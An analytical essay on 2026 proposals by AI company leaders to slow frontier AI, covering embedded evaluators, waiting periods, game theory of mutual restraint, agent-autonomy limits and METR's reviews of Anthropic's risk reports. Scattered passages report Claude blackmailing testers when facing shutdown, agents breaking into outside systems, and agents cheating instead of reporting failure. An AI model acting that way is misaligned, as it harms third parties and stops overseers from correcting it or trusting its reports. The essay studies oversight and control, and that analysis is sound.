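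Amodei also said he had not supported slowing down in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Models can now do all of these things, so he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

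Amodei's case for slowing down therefore depends on agents already existing, because he wants to study them. Their existence is a good reason to expect more from safety research now than in 2023, but a weaker reason to have opposed a slowdown then, because the extra time could have been used for more than research. He says that pacing would give society longer to debate how to use AI, and governments could have started that debate, or trained inspectors, while the models were still weak. His argument could also justify postponing a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

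He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

The first step is for each company to host embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers with employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators could see an AI helping to build its successor months before any release. The tests that he and Hassabis had proposed that summer might miss this.

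The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of agreement, the easiest of which would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have every country test its models before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

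The third step is important because Amodei accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. In November he said that lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hopes for an extra year or two, so democracies would have to lengthen their lead or persuade China to slow down too.

### Who agreed, and to what

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when other CEOs responded to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. Musk quoted it about an hour later and added, "Dario is right." Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was "correct for meeting this critical moment", but that the details needed working through.

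Altman's agreement was the most specific. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because it had too much safety work to do. Days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had promised to support international rules on when development should "slow or stop" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

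Musk's three-word statement did not commit SpaceXAI to any specific action. He had been more concrete that summer, when he told The Economist that competitors should have a week or two to examine each new model. He thought they would understand it better than government officials and would have an incentive to find its faults. But competitors would also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults. A two-week review would also delay a release without changing how much the model could do on its own.

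Berkowitz counts Hassabis's post as an endorsement by Google, but Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, so the post is better evidence of his own view than of what the lab would do. The post was consistent with his remarks at Davos, where he had wanted a slightly slower pace if others would coordinate, and Amodei's plan supplied some of that coordination.

Every part of Amodei's plan after the first has a clear condition. Altman sounded more willing to act alone, saying OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Neither said how much his company would slow down.

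### The objections from Meta and Nvidia

Zuckerberg kept Meta out of the talks about a coordinated slowdown. According to Huamani, he wrote on X that it was up to each lab to go no faster than safety allowed, and that doing so was in the lab's own interest. He thought a lab could slow down without its rivals' agreement, as Meta had with Muse.

Zuckerberg is right that a company can delay a model by itself. But that company alone loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never buy its products. Liability for harm would correct part of this imbalance. Amodei later answered the argument without mentioning Zuckerberg. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting existing liability law to stay in force but disagreeing with people who think it is enough to ensure safety.

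Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips needed for faster AI development, went further than Zuckerberg. Huamani reports that Huang said market forces were already enough, so "we don't need any new laws". He thought each company should pace itself until it was confident it had something the market would appreciate.

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, raised the problem of China. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their calls were either an election stunt or an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The challenge was fair, whatever Sacks's motives, because a company that promises to slow down once everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until the others agree.

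### Can the companies keep a joint promise?

Six days after the leaders' posts, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Customers have an interest in the matter because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly have less reason to compete for customers.

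The suit makes Amodei's second step riskier. A company can normally decide on its own to delay a model. But if a court treated public support for pacing as an agreement, lawyers might tell chief executives to say less about their plans, which would make it harder for each company to know whether its rivals were slowing down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to permit safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

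The White House helped with the easier parts of the plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. He also praised the administration for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. Evaluators could make a promise to slow down more credible by checking whether each company kept it. But advocating evaluators is weaker than requiring them, and Amodei still wanted a law. The hotline lets governments tell each other what went wrong but doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

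### Part 2 and Anthropic's own measures

Part 2 appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He repeats his earlier reasons about authoritarian states and the benefits of AI. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He had changed his mind about slowing down since January, but he still opposed stopping.

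He proposes five principles for laws on frontier AI:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
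4. A "speed limit" would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency able to extend the period.
5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

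The second principle closes the gap in his June proposal, which let the government block only deployment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the federal law would also set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas.

Anthropic took several steps of its own, which go some way towards meeting Sacks's challenge:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
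- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Parekh (2026) adds in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. He notes that Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

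Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the pretraining delay. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. The count is little indication of how serious the issues were.

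Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers out of capabilities work was itself a sacrifice. An embedded evaluator with access to Anthropic's schedules could settle the question.

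Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such measures in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work, but objects that Anthropic also races to build the strongest models, which encourages everyone else to do the same. He adds that a company in second place could set a good example too.

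### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would delay various milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one stage of training and kept its other research going, so it lost much less than six weeks of progress.

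The six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by an estimated two or three days, but its main purpose was to secure the model and improve its alignment before training it. If the delay prevented the theft of the weights, it would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

Waiting periods do more because companies would repeat them with every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long these periods would delay superintelligence (ASI).

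| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research, according to Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work, according to Lifland | Superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Both analyses use the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. His figures for the longer period also make the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

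The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a company that uses the old one for 14 days loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of old-model work, which it can make up in a little over two days with the new model. These losses add up over many generations, but each is less than 14 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) did a simpler calculation. He assumed six more generations of Claude before people lost control and no progress during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He was appalled, and considered even this estimate too optimistic. He compared Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow down to 85.

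None of these figures comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even a 60-day wait would add only about four months. Amodei calls the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted a small first step, and says the company may lengthen it. He could also reply that the fifth principle might delay a dangerous model for much longer than any fixed waiting period. The length of that delay would depend on officials correctly judging whether the model's safeguards were good enough, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment can yet avoid contested judgements. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

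Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed.

Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals carry on, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. The commenter who defended Anthropic on LessWrong gave an example of how stopping alone could backfire. If Anthropic had about an 80% chance of building advanced AI quickly without disaster, and its rivals had only a 60% chance, its departure would make things worse. The example depends on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals, which is hard for anyone at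 Anthropic to judge impartially. It also assumes that the rivals would go just as fast with Anthropic gone, although they are hurrying partly to compete with it.

### Pace and autonomy

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It does not mean making AI less autonomous either. Under his first, second and fifth principles, the government or the company would decide whether to train or deploy a model, and evaluators would watch how the company did so. An assessor might well consider an agent's permissions, but none of these principles limits how long an approved agent may work alone or specifies which actions need a person's consent.

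The speed limit is the exception, because it forbids a particular use of agents. If Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March, it must wait until 15 March before using agents that run on that model to make the next one more capable. In the meantime, agents running on the previous model can continue that research with no added supervision.

The rule restricts what people use the model for, not how independently it works. A researcher would break it by asking the new model for advice on making its successor more capable, even if she then did all the work herself. Because safety and security work is exempt, an agent could still spend the whole two weeks looking for flaws in Anthropic's security on its own.

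The exemption will also require difficult decisions. Pachocki pointed out that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. His example was training models on people's feedback about their answers, which advanced alignment and was also essential to making early AI assistants useful. If a new Claude invented a similar method on its third day, Anthropic would have to decide whether that counted as safety research.

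Amodei rejects one form of autonomy outright. He thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successor, and that AI build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He intends the speed limit to prevent this, and compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But a waiting period would not by itself require a person to take part. A company could wait 60 days, let the new model build its successor alone, then wait another 60 days. People would have two months to examine each generation, but the law would need a separate rule requiring someone to understand it before the next one begins.

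## Which limits on autonomy the leaders have accepted

The companies have accepted some limits on what an agent may do without human involvement, but most of these limits appear in product rules and technical documents that get less attention than their leaders' essays.

### Five companies and five limits

In the table, a "commitment" is a limit the company has said it will keep to, and a "practice" is one it follows without having promised to continue. "Absent" means the company has announced no such limit or has only suggested one. "Unclear" means the evidence is inconclusive, since a company may have a rule that its leader has never mentioned.

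| Company | Asking a person before consequential actions | Accepting shutdown | Being monitored while acting | Restricted use of agents in AI research | A leading model that cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Practice: at launch, ChatGPT agent asked before purchases | Commitment: models should follow a chain of command | Practice, with gaps: the automatic reviewer was off during the July attack | Practice: people set priorities and decide what to scale up | Absent |
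| Google | Unclear: users choose which apps Gemini Spark can reach | Unclear | Unclear: Hassabis has asked all companies for better tools | Commitment: some human oversight will remain | Absent |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Commitment: part of Claude's constitution | Practice, with gaps | Practice: a 14-day wait, as an experiment | Absent |
| Meta | Unclear: Zuckerberg's own agent orders groceries unasked | Unclear | Unclear: a private mode hides users' requests from Meta | Absent: Zuckerberg has only proposed reserving most computing power for people | Absent |
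| SpaceXAI | Practice: Grok Bot comes back when something needs approval | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Absent |

All five companies' leading models can take actions. Google's AlphaFold cannot, but it only predicts the shapes of molecules. Customers can choose to use ChatGPT or Claude without connecting it to anything, but they can reverse that choice in a minute.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about shutdown. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An agent that followed this chain would stop when someone with authority told it to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude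 asks it not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down.

Both documents describe how each company wants its models to behave, but training does not always produce that behaviour. In experiments, Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail when it faced shutdown. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any instruction to do so in the company's chain of command.

Monitoring is easier to verify because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers automated monitoring of agents inside the company, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can block an action. Some of the monitoring is asynchronous, so it examines an agent's work afterwards. It could catch an agent that spends a week collecting passwords, but would be too late to stop one that deletes a database in a second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic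 Risk Report*, also lists a section of the company's report about an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders examine the risks from agents that AI companies use internally, in a pilot exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part.

Meta's private mode protects users from Meta, but it also makes dangerous agents harder to find. If the same fault appeared in a million people's agents, each user might see only one odd purchase, and Meta might not see the pattern.

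The limits on automating AI research are the weakest the companies have accepted. Google's limit rules out only complete automation, and OpenAI's limit conflicts with its plan to build a fully automated researcher.

### Microsoft puts control first

Microsoft, which also builds AI models, has gone further than the five companies in stating in writing that an agent should fail rather than break a rule. Its draft code of conduct, published on 14 September 2026, would require its models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

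Microsoft's rule about failure is useful because an agent trained with rewards only for finishing a task gets the full reward even if it cheats. Under the rule, a diary manager that could get a restaurant table only by impersonating another diner would have to report that it had found nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tended to cheat rather than report failure.

Microsoft has not trained any model on the code. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company asked for public comments and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide models built in 2027 and later. The code shows what Microsoft wants, but there will be no evidence that the company can achieve it until Microsoft has trained models on the code and outsiders have tested them.

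Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot" and told Reuters that the labs should now coordinate to keep control of the technology. He had earlier promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would be limited, controllable and subordinate to people (Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*).

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in his essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026) that companies should treat an AI model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or be working for someone else. He writes that they should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task".

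Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. He bases this on a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. For example, a company could tell its scheduling agent never to email clients, and the agent would probably obey. The company could also give the agent an account that cannot send email outside the company. The account restriction would still work if the agent's training had failed or an attacker had tricked it.

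Nadella warns against using one opaque model to watch another, which he compares to nested black boxes. This is a fair objection to many guardrails, including the one Bengio proposes, which would also be a neural network, though one without goals. Even with such a guardrail, Nadella would want ordinary permissions and a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action.

An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July. Nadella's advice also suits Microsoft's business, because the company sells much of the software in which customers would set these controls.

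Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) assesses whether a model can do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research, and whether people can still direct, modify and shut it down. The company has not offered to give up agents. The draft code and Nadella's essay assume that agents will do important work, and are intended to ensure that a person can overrule them.

### "We would hold back if others did"

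Hassabis has said that restraint must be collective, and other leaders have made similar points. A leader who says their company would hold back if others did could be describing either of two situations, which call for different remedies.

Suppose that two companies each decide whether to build more autonomous agents or hold back. The numbers below are invented. They show how good the result is for the company making the choice, taking into account both its profits and the danger it shares with everyone else. In the first situation, building alone is worth 2:

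| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company builds** | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. If the rival holds back, the company does best by holding back too. It builds only because it fears that the rival will build and leave it with 0.

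In this situation, a company will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one half. An outside evaluator who raised a company's confidence that its rival would hold back from 40% to 60% would lead it to hold back instead of building, without any law or penalty.

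In the second situation, building alone is worth 4, perhaps because the lone builder wins most of the market:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company builds** | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma. Building is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than holding back. Even a company that was certain its rival had stopped would do better by continuing to build. Neither a promise nor an evaluator who could only report what each company was doing would help. A penalty of more than 1 for building would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

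If rivals face the same choice repeatedly, they can sometimes penalize each other for breaking an agreement. A company that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but if its rival then builds in every later round, the company gets 2 less each time than it would have under the agreement. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. This works for many business agreements, but it would fail if one round of recursive self-improvement could give a company a permanent lead, because the cheated rival would never get a chance to retaliate.

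Taken literally, the leaders' conditional promises imply a stag hunt, in which each company would rather pause than keep building if all the others pause. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he would support a pause if every other big company were willing, which implies that he would not want to be the only one still building. Yet at Stanford he said the companies were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each gains by building even if the others pause, and he wanted governments involved. Amodei's plan addresses both problems, with evaluators to assure companies that the others are complying and laws to enforce compliance. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling, alone if necessary, but added that "broader interventions are required".

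Zuckerberg thinks a lab serves its own interest by going no faster than safety allows, so in his view a company that holds back alone would get more than 0. Neither table fits this position.

A company could be in a prisoners' dilemma without being greedy. Amodei argues that his "race to the top" works better if Anthropic leads. A chief executive who believes his company is the most careful might think it best for everyone if his company kept building while the others stopped. If several chief executives believed this, they would all keep building.

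How a company responds to good evidence that a rival has stopped should show whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoners' dilemma. In a stag hunt it would stop too, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma it would try to get ahead. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a small test of its competitors. But if they carry on, it may only be because they think a six-week delay is too short to matter or that Anthropic gave up very little.

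A company that sincerely wanted to hold back if others did would also have a reason to publish its terms. For example, it might offer to keep agents from working on their successors for more than eight hours without human review, starting on 1 March, if its rivals accepted the same rule and let evaluators check. None of the five leaders appears to have made such an offer about agents. Without terms, nobody can tell whether rivals have met the condition, so the promise to hold back never takes effect.

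### How Anthropic's promises have held up

Anthropic has made more specific promises than most of its rivals, so critics have more to hold it to. One of its main promises was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of dropping a commitment when it adopted version 3 of the policy. He said earlier versions had committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

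Calvin also complained about a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company, and pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of complaints and a long reply from Amodei.

Amodei defended the new policy and the second framework as necessary for flexibility. He regarded Claude's share of development work as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, but argued that it had made many sacrifices for safety. His examples included strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California safety law when regulation was very unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to act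 in several cases.

Most of the items on Amodei's list deal with misuse, disclosure or competition with China, and do not limit what Claude may do on its own. The exception is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which was partly about fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic risked losing a powerful customer to defend its limit on those weapons, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a promise in an essay.

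Companies have some good reasons to keep their rules flexible. A company that wrote its rules in 2023 could not have known which tests would be useful in 2026, and a bad rule might stop harmless work. But people want a commitment to stop because the company will be under pressure to continue when the time comes. If the company can rewrite the commitment then, outsiders should not rely on it.

The change shows that Anthropic was no longer willing to commit in advance to stopping alone. It does not show that Anthropic was insincere about holding back with others, because a company that stops alone gets 0 in both payoff tables and so would have a reason to drop a unilateral promise in either situation. Amodei still says the company would stop if it decided that safe AI was impossible, but he has not said what evidence would persuade it. In November he proposed a law that would block models with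 inadequate safeguards. It would restore much of what Calvin says the policy had lost, and Anthropic could not rewrite it alone.

Anthropic has also been inconsistent about why Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests. According to Calvin, it told Congress in a letter that this was best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of "misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

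The second explanation is more convincing. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they broke into other people's systems. It also cannot explain an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic concluded that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and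 the way it had trained the models.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This reassurance is worrying because it relies on the models' limited capability, and Anthropic is working to make them more capable. If limited capability is all that keeps the models safe, better safeguards need to be in place before they improve.

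Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on the use of AI to speed up AI research. After seeing extensive non-public data, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed that threshold since its previous risk report.

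This time Anthropic redacted the evidence, removing most of what METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

That is a legitimate reason, especially for a company that wants AI to advance more slowly. If Anthropic has found a way for agents to do research twice as fast, publishing it would help everyone else do the same. But the same concern makes it harder to give rivals assurance about how fast Anthropic is moving, because some of the evidence would also help them catch up. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reading everything and publishing only a verdict. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so rivals can learn something without seeing the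 evidence, if they trust METR's judgement.
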